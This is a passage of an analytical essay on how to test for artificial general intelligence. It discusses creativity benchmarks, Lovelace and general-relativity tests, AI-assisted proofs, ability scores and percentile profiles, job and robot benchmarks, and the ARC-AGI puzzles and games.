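Researchers can use dozens of exercises to avoid depending on a single one. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, searched 3,101 papers for creativity benchmarks and ran 83 models on 67 text-based ones. The tasks cover brainstorming, problem solving, science and mathematics, stories, figurative language and humor. In one, the model has to work out how to realign a stuck desk drawer using objects such as a paint roller, an ice cube tray and a pair of pajamas.

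Models that were good at one kind of creative task tended to be good at the others. A single statistical factor explained 81.5% of the variation in scores across the six areas. This is good evidence that language models' creative abilities are related, at least in text.

It is less clear that the factor should be called "creativity". Beaty and colleagues argue that it is separable from intelligence, and they show that it remains after they remove the effect of a letter-puzzle test of reasoning. But that test was only moderately related to the creativity scores. An index that combines knowledge, reasoning and coding had a rank correlation of 0.77 with them (1 would mean identical rankings), and removing the effect of that index would have been more convincing. Most of what AGC-Bench measures could be general ability applied to creative tasks.

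Their experiment on instructions supports their view better. They gave 18 models the same questions under two instructions, "be creative" and "be effective". The instruction to be creative raised scores about four times as much as switching on extended reasoning did in a separate group of models. Evaluators who don't ask for creativity may therefore underestimate it. But more elaborate prompts can lower scores. In *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models did worse on the ten-word test when told to answer as a genius such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie.

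Beaty and colleagues also compared 201 people with 80 models on five tasks, including writing a short story and completing a metaphor. The top person scored 0.65 and the top model 0.53, on a scale where 0 is average. These scores compare only the best performer from each group, and there were more people than models, but they have attracted attention as a sign that people are still ahead. For a claim about AGI, the typical person matters more than the best one. People made up about 72% of those compared and roughly the same share of the top 30, so neither group was clearly overrepresented at the top of the ranking.

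The scoring is also a weak basis for ranking models against people. It measured novelty and variety with word vectors, and appropriateness only through a pass-or-fail check that the answer was on topic. The resulting rankings also differed sharply from those on the full benchmark. Ministral 8B, a small model, rose from 69th of 80 on the full benchmark to 3rd on these five tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last.

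Using an AI judge instead would have introduced a different problem, bias towards AI answers. Beaty and colleagues trained a judge on ratings by leading models, and it gave AI answers an average of 33.5 out of 50 and human answers 22.1. Warning it about its bias and telling it who had written each answer reduced the gap from 11.4 points to 7.4. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality. But on a separate collection of short stories, human raters gave GPT-4 and human writers nearly identical scores, while an earlier AI judge scored GPT-4 much higher. Until AI judges improve, evaluators should use human raters who do not know which answers came from a machine.

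### The Lovelace tests

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned this into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). Ferrucci later led the team that built Watson. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

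- It produces some output, such as a story.
- The output comes from a process that the machine can repeat, and not from a hardware fault.
- Its designers, or people with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

The idea is that if designers can trace a story back to rules they wrote, the originality is theirs. This made sense for the story-writing programs of the time, because their programmers had written most of the plot structure by hand.

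The test works badly for language models. If explaining a sentence means tracing it through billions of learned numbers, nobody can do it, and almost everything a model writes would pass, including a dull email. If it is enough to say that the model learned to predict text and this is what it predicted, nothing would pass. The test measures how well engineers understand their machines. It implies that a machine would stop being creative if engineers understood it perfectly, and by the same argument people would stop being creative if neuroscience fully explained the brain.

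Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proposed a more practical version in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014). A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints in ordinary language. One of Riedl's examples is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee checks that the request is realistic for an average person. The system passes if the evaluator judges the result to be a valid work of the chosen type that satisfies the constraints. To get a score rather than a pass or fail, evaluators can keep adding constraints until the system fails.

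Riedl's test has the right human baseline, and its odd constraints make it unlikely that a system can copy an existing work. Current language models should do well on it when the work is a piece of writing. In a similar benchmark used by Schapiro and colleagues, models write short stories that must include specified characters, objects and motives, and AI judges grade them. GPT-5 (2025) scored 8.6 out of 10. The judges are probably biased towards AI writing, so the exact figure is doubtful, but only an enormous bias could give incompetent stories that score.

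The weakness of Riedl's test is that it doesn't require the work to be good. A clumsy story with a talking cat still satisfies a request for one. The test works as a necessary marker, since ordinary people can pass it, and a pass is evidence that a system can combine ideas on request. It is much weaker evidence that the system can explore a form and find something worth keeping.

### Rediscovering general relativity

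Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a far harder test. Developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He still favored the test in August 2026, when Kanchwala (2026) reported his forecast in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

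This test is appealing because the answer cannot be in the training data, so a success would be new to the model, and physicists could check it against the theory they already have. A success would also be a clear case of transforming, since general relativity replaced the idea of gravity as a force with the curvature of space and time.

A model trained up to 1911 would still start with much of the material for general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had realized by 1907 that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. Mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's laws. The model would have to connect these ideas and observations and find the right equations, which took Einstein several more years.

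According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test defines superintelligence, not AGI, because Einstein was an extreme exception among humans. Musk is right if AGI means matching ordinary people. Practically everyone alive would fail the test, so a system's failure is almost no evidence about whether it is an AGI.

Passing this test would be remarkable but not quite sufficient evidence of general intelligence, because a system could be creative enough to invent general relativity yet lack the versatility to handle everyday tasks such as planning a party.

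Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that current models could not pass. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and AI systems are becoming very good at it. Induction finds a rule from many examples, which is roughly what happens when a language model learns from text. Abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because so little data needed explaining, and nobody can deduce axioms, because deductions start from them. Zahavy argues that Einstein got there by an intuitive "jump" from experience, and that language models have no mechanism for this.

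The historical half of this argument is persuasive, but the claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a jump is much less so. Models routinely make small abductive guesses, such as when a programmer shows one a strange error and it suggests a cause. Perhaps they cannot do this for the foundations of physics, but the difference would then be one of difficulty, and a missing mechanism is not the obvious explanation. Zahavy proposes giving AI a simulated physical world to reason about. If a language model without one passed Hassabis's test, that would refute the claim of structural incapability.

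The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, so a model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. The History LLMs project at the University of Zurich has trained small models, called Ranke-4B, on text up to different cutoff dates, including 1913. They learned from about 80 billion tokens, or word fragments, whereas leading models learn from trillions. The project aims to study how people in the past thought, and it would be unfair to expect new physics from models of that size.

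A model could also pass the test without being creative. A scanned old book in its training data may contain a modern introduction that mentions Einstein. The researchers also know the answer, so they could give it away by asking whether gravity might be related to geometry. If they generated a million theories and picked the right one, most of the credit would belong to them. The rules would have to fix the questions in advance and require the model to choose its own best theory.

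An easier version of this test would suit AGI better. Evaluators could take ordinary research papers published after a model's training data ends, describe the problem each one addressed, and see whether the model proposes an idea as good as the published one. Competent researchers do this as part of their job, so the test would still be hard, but failing it would be some evidence against AGI.

### The mathematics of 2026

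On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

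Proofs like this avoid most of the difficulties of the short tests. A model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had written. Appropriateness is hard to judge in a poem, but in a proof it is mostly a matter of correctness, which Lean can check without a human or AI judge. We still have to work out who had the ideas.

Credit for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis belongs to both Levent Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This doesn't show how Claude would have done alone. But excellent mathematicians without Claude had failed for 167 years, so it would be strange to say that Claude only wrote up Alpöge's ideas. The proof is strong evidence that a person and an AI together can be creative at the highest level, and somewhat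 weaker evidence of the AI's own creativity.

OpenAI's results involved less human help. On October 6 the company posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A single prompt leaves a mathematician little room to steer, so most of the ideas must have come from the model.

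The model made progress on only about 9% of the problems, but these were research problems, and an average adult would have solved none of them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. Three withdrawals out of 722 hardly change the overall result. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, so readers have to examine the rest more carefully.

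In Boden's terms, most of this looks like exploring. Mathematics has fixed rules for what counts as a proof, and the AI found things within those rules that people had missed. The boundary between exploring a field and changing it is not sharp, because a hard proof may need new concepts, which sometimes change the field. It will take years to know whether these proofs did that, because it depends on whether mathematicians use their methods for other things.

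Hassabis sets a higher bar in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. He says AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, or be a new Picasso or Mozart, and that solving an equation or a conjecture is not enough. NewsNowGR quotes the Greek writer Giorgos Evangelopoulos making a similar point in response to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Evangelopoulos compares AI to someone who is good at finding a needle after other people have built the haystack and pointed to it. He says it is still up to humans to choose which haystacks are worth building, and he calls that choice "the most interesting half".

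It matters who poses a problem, because a good question can be worth more than its answer, and humans posed the Riemann hypothesis and presumably most of OpenAI's 4,000 problems. But people also do a great deal of creative work on questions that somebody else chose. An architect designs the building the client wants, and Mozart wrote the Requiem on commission. If solving other people's problems didn't count as creative, most working artists and scientists wouldn't count as creative either.

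### The missing creative spark

Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark and only saves time. The claim about saving time was reasonable as a description of one researcher's daily work. But proofs from other models that autumn showed that AI in general can do more than save time, since nobody had been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI, however long they spent on it. Goertzel's impression of Astra could still be correct.

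The "spark" is harder to assess because Goertzel doesn't say how anyone could detect it. If it means producing ideas that are new and good, AI systems have it in mathematics. If it means originality that transforms a field, AI systems probably still lack it, but so do nearly all humans. Neither reading gives a reason to deny that a system is an AGI.

A third reading is that current models lack initiative. They answer the question they are given and don't look for a better one. This is true of the products most people use, but developers design those products to wait for requests, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what the models could do. Evaluators could test initiative directly by asking a model and a group of graduate students to pick a problem in their field that they think is worth a year's work, then having experts rank the proposals without knowing who wrote them.

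## Testing versatility across abilities and jobs

An AI system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis may still be unable to remember what its user said yesterday, so evaluators can't infer versatility from success in one field, however impressive. They can measure versatility by testing a list of mental abilities one at a time, as psychologists do with people, or by giving the system real work.

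### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues took the first approach. They adapted ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of ten points, so a score of 100% counts as AGI. They divided each ability's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind, and one each for planning and adapting to an unstated rule.

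Many of the questions are easy for people. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with moldy chips inside and walks to the cashier, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mold. A question about memory storage asks for the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before.

| Ability | Examples | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
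| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip, finding a hidden rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
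| Visual processing | Recognizing objects, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting, moving a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point improvement came from vision and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked completely. Most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics and literacy. GPT-5 gained nothing on either kind of long-term memory, and it got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts.

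In their framework, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but graders can choose the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, and it also means two careful graders could give the same model different scores.

Anyone judging a current model in late 2026 has no official score to use, because in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably do much better on reasoning and vision, but improvement in memory storage is less certain. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes GPT-6 Astra writing its own software libraries to solve unfamiliar games, then losing what it had learned when the session ended. Forrester still calls Astra an AGI because its definition of the lowest stage requires less.

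A harness that saves notes between sessions could earn some of the ten points for memory storage, for instance by retrieving a grocery list. It is less clear that notes could replace what a new employee learns in six months on the job.

### Why the total can mislead

GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. Adding the points lets a strength in mathematics make up for a complete failure of memory, a property that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) calls compensability. Hendrycks and colleagues, who devised the score, also warn that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten results.

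A stricter rule requires every ability to reach a minimum score. If the minimum is ten points, GPT-5 passes only on literacy and mathematics. If it is five, GPT-5 passes on half of the abilities. GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage, so it fails the rule at any minimum above zero.

There are also rules in between. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses a family of averages, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores and p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness:

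AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering p makes the weak scores count for more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. If a generous grader had given GPT-5 a single point for memory storage, its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to about 49%, while its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58%. To address this, the paper calculates the average for many values of p and measures the area under the resulting curve. This avoids relying on one value of p, but the result is still a single number, so the reader can't tell from it what is wrong with the system.

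A different problem with the strict rule is that it would exclude some people. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing as a small child, so she would have scored close to zero on two of the ten abilities, but she earned a university degree and wrote several books. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could barely form new memories of facts or events, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on an intelligence test. It would be strange to say either lacked general intelligence.

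However, Molaison needed care for the rest of his life and could not have done most jobs. He had kept his intelligence but lost much of the versatility that this definition of AGI requires. It seems sensible to set a firm minimum for abilities that most tasks depend on, including memory storage, and to be more tolerant of weaknesses elsewhere. Slowness is the easiest weakness to tolerate. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and they recommend measuring it separately.

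### A profile of percentiles

Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties overlap only partly with the ten abilities above. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics and literacy are not separate faculties, so being good at school subjects gives a model less of an advantage.

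In their protocol, evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be kept private and vary in format, and an outside party should audit the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

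The result is a profile with no overall total. If a system beat 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning, Burnell and colleagues would say that it has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. They expect a system that beats the median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. They would want further checks even on a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

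Percentiles are easier to interpret than raw scores, but they exaggerate small differences on tasks that almost everyone finds easy. Suppose 95% of people can name at least 98 out of 100 household objects. A system that names 97 would be in the bottom 5%, even though it made only one more mistake than many of the people above it. The judge should therefore look at raw scores too.

A more serious limitation is that nobody can fill in the whole profile yet. The profiles in the March 2026 paper are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for four of the ten faculties (metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition).

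### The jagged profile

Hendrycks and colleagues call the profile of current models "jagged", meaning far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. As a recent example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often has trouble working out what the user wanted.

Some of this jaggedness comes from the choice of scale. When researchers measure abilities relative to the average person, that person's profile is flat by definition. If they used GPT-5 as the baseline instead, humans would look very jagged, with excellent memory for yesterday's events and very poor knowledge of chemistry. But claims of human-level AI compare AI with humans, so AI's weaknesses still count. These weaknesses also explain why an exam score predicts less about a language model than about a person.

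### Performance and generality on one grid

In 2023, Morris and colleagues drew a grid that separates how well a system performs from how broad it is. The rows are levels of performance, and the two columns are narrow and general systems. The examples below show where they placed systems at the time.

| Level | Compared with people | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
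| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Watson | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The grid shows how Deep Blue could be three levels above ChatGPT and still be further from AGI. It also allows for systems whose ability varies between tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, and so rated them emerging overall.

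A general system reaches a level by meeting the standard on most cognitive tasks. A system can therefore count as a competent AGI even if it has no long-term memory, as long as few of the tasks on the judge's list need it. The 2026 profile is better in this respect because a bad result remains visible.

A system's level on the grid can't be read directly from such a profile. Both use percentiles, but the grid compares the system with skilled adults, while the profile compares it with adults in general. A system could be better at bookkeeping than 60% of adults and still be much worse than nearly all bookkeepers.

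### The general factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a narrower sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers estimate its strength by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. This sum typically captures 40–60% of the variation.

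If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share that the general factor captures is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K.

If every pair of four tests had a correlation of 0.9, a general factor would account for 92.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 25% if the tests were uncorrelated.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this method to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, one factor captured 90% of the variation. Some of this was because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed this trend, the factor still captured 77%.

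The "fall" in the title refers to the general factor's shrinking share of the variation in models' scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer suggests that models began to specialize when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

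This could be true, but the last figure is very weak evidence for it. With only four models, even four unrelated tests would typically produce a figure of around 60% by chance. Krakauer also recalculated the factor while adding models one at a time to a single growing sample, and its share fell only slightly, from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3% at the end. Krakauer describes the results as provisional because the samples are small.

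Krakauer also argues that a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about these correlations. That seems wrong, because a general factor describes differences within a group of systems and doesn't measure how capable any of them is. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If every model scored zero, the scores wouldn't vary and the test would drop out of the analysis, which would then miss the most important gap in the models' abilities. If every model were better than humans at everything, but each had its own strengths, the general factor could be very weak.

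The general factor is still useful for predicting scores on tests nobody has run, as long as those tests resemble the ones in the analysis. The same limit applies to the factor that links models' scores on creative tasks.

### Jobs as tests

Testing abilities separately does not show whether a system can combine them to get something done. Burnell and colleagues accept this and say that such tests are no substitute for testing a system on the actual work.

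Nilsson's 2005 employment test is the broadest version of this idea. It measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Those jobs require an enormous range of abilities, and employers have an incentive to notice bad work. However, machines often take over a job without doing it the way a person did, as when push-button elevators replaced elevator operators without any intelligence. The rule against pooling different systems is needed here too, because otherwise a thousand special-purpose machines could in principle pass the test together.

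Goertzel's robot student test at least requires a single system, since one robot has to earn the whole degree. When Goertzel proposed it, passing the exams would have been strong evidence that the machine had learned from the course. A current language model may already have been trained on the textbook, so its exam results show very little about its ability to learn. The test would work better with material the model can't have seen, such as a language the examiners had just invented.

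Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which deals with this problem better. A judge designs several days of work that someone could do on a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. For example, the system might train as a call center operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional.

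The job isn't revealed in advance, so developers can't prepare the system for it, and a job that lasts several days should expose a system that doesn't retain its training from one day to the next. But each trial covers only one job. A system could pass because it happened to be given call-center work, yet be very bad at bookkeeping. A judge would therefore need many trials, each with a human professional for comparison, which would be expensive. If the judge can choose any profession, the test also requires more breadth than an ordinary person has.

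### What the work benchmarks found

Benchmarks of paid work are cheaper to run because their tasks are fixed. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the expert in about 71% of comparisons.

The Remote Labor Index gives a very different impression. It contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including design, architecture, video animation and data analysis, and represents more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The AI must complete each project to the standard a client would expect from a professional. The same GPT-5.2 succeeded 2.5% of the time, according to a chart in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital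 Labor Automation*.

Both results could be accurate, because GDPval tasks are shorter and a model gets credit for each comparison it wins or ties, while a freelance project can fail because of a single corrupted file or ugly animation. The gap is a good reason to distrust any headline about the percentage of human work AI can do, unless it includes the length of the tasks and the criteria for success.

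Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety has since reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the new results to July 2026 and gives a slightly higher score of 16.1% for Fable 5. Some of the increase may come from a better harness that the center introduced at the same time. More capable models have come out since July, so the best systems in December would probably score above 16%.

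Fable 5's 16% is more impressive than it sounds, because a freelancer who could do every project in one of the 23 fields, and nothing in the others, would complete only about 4% of an evenly divided set. Compared with a single person, Fable 5 was already unusually versatile. But a person could learn a second field, and the index doesn't test whether the AI could, so the comparison favours the AI in that respect.

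Researchers at UC Berkeley found a result in between with a benchmark of assignments from working professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that AI agents completed about one in four.

These benchmarks also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us*, point out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and mostly self-contained. Employees also have to find out what the client needs, chase colleagues for missing files, and remember why the team rejected an idea months ago. Even a very high score therefore wouldn't show that AI could do the whole job.

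### Coffee, laundry and robots

Wozniak's coffee test also requires a body, and it takes place in an unfamiliar house, which is meant to present the robot with surprises. Robots can already make coffee in places their operators have prepared. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store* describes six robots that made 147 coffees during a day in a Shanghai shop. But the robot on cleaning duty encountered a full trash can, wandered out of the store and failed to return to its original position.

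In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis put nine language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model wrote code to direct the robot while separate software kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs for each of ten tasks, then attempted the tasks in rooms with a different layout and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

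The successes in that total were again spread unevenly across tasks. Astra did extremely well at playing a toy piano, using an abacus, working at a conveyor and walking around a warehouse, and these four tasks probably account for about 40 of its successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models put away five dishes in total. The models persistently struggled to close the robot's fingers around objects.

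The choice of tasks can decide which model wins. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looked at another benchmark, on which GPT-6 Astra briefly beat specialized robot models. Astra excelled at tasks requiring general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements, so a couple more precision tasks could have put a different model first.

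Longer jobs are harder still. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark from late November with 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops and offices. None of the nine models tested finished any of them with a realistic robot body. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 46 of 80 separate short tasks (57.5%). A model with that success rate at each step would complete a job of five independent steps about 6% of the time.

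Even if the definition of AGI excludes physical tasks, a judge still has to ask whether these failures come from the robot's body or the model's decisions. The body clearly affects the results. With free-floating grippers in place of the realistic body, Fable 5.2 finished five of the 16 jobs. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment with physical robot arms in which better control software, with no change to the model, raised Astra's success rate at standing up bottles from five in ten to ten in ten.

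But the body does not explain every failure, because Fable 5.2 still failed 11 jobs with the floating grippers. An earlier experiment, Butter-Bench, separated the two causes more cleanly by using a robot vacuum cleaner that needed no hands. Jacobs reports in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that people completed 95% of its household tasks under the same conditions, while the best language model completed only 40%. Those models date from 2025, and repeating the experiment with current ones would teach us more about general intelligence than another test of gripping a plate.

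## Testing versatility on unfamiliar tasks

Once someone publishes a list of abilities or jobs, developers can train a system for everything on it. François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, built a theory of intelligence around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. Skill alone therefore reveals little about a system's intelligence, so it is better to measure how efficiently the system learns something new.

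Two players may be equally good at a card game even though one learned it in an evening and the other needed ten million hands. A test of skill at that game can't distinguish them. But if both start learning a different card game, the quick learner will probably play it well long before the other.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill across a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. In simplified form:

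intelligence ≈ the average, over tasks, of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill on an equally unfamiliar task, but the first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 190. Dividing by the sum of knowledge and experience means dividing by 20 for the first system and 200 for the second, so the first is ten times as intelligent on that task by this measure.

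The full definition measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. No general method can calculate that length, so researchers have to approximate the definition with tests.

A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. Efficient learning only needs to be one manifestation of intelligence to serve as a marker of it.

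The denominator is a bigger problem. A language model has been trained on trillions of words before it meets a new task, so applying the formula literally would give it a very low score even if it learned the task faster than any person. But someone who wants to know whether a system can handle new work has little reason to care how much training came before. For judging AGI, it seems better to ignore that history and measure how quickly the system learns from now on, as long as the task really is new to it.

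### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's 2019 paper came with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The puzzles rely on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, so wide reading shouldn't help much. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through huge numbers of possible rules. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

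Some of that skill may come from familiarity with the test format. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers trained models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle as a grid of numbers and wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC puzzles use that colour code, but the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The format had clearly appeared in the model's training data, though this doesn't show how much that raised its score.

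Accuracy also doesn't measure how efficiently a system reaches its answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

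The player gets no rules and no stated goal. In a hypothetical game of this type, pressing a key might move a blue square, and the square might rotate when it touches a red bar. The player would have to discover both facts, guess that the square should match a shape in the corner, and plan a route that rotates it the right number of times. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

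The designers banned letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green meaning "go", and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. Except in the easy opening levels, random moves should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, half to test companies' models and half for a competition.

More than 450 members of the public tried candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people attempted each game, and each person had one attempt, which usually lasted no more than 20 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

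The foundation therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true collectively, but an individual would do much worse. The figures for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, about 42%. In one game, only 2 of 14 people finished. The private games are harder, so a system that finishes them all does considerably better than a typical adult in the same conditions.

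### How the scoring works

At launch, the score for each completed level was

(human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1.

If the human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 0.25. If the AI needs 100, it scores 0.01. Squaring the ratio gives blind trial and error almost no credit. But in official tests, the foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so the AI that needs 100 would be stopped at 50 and score 0.

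Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the total and the first a fifteenth.

A low percentage does not necessarily mean that a model failed most of the games, because the score also depends on how many actions it took. A model that beat every level of every game, but always took twice as many actions as the human, would score 25%.

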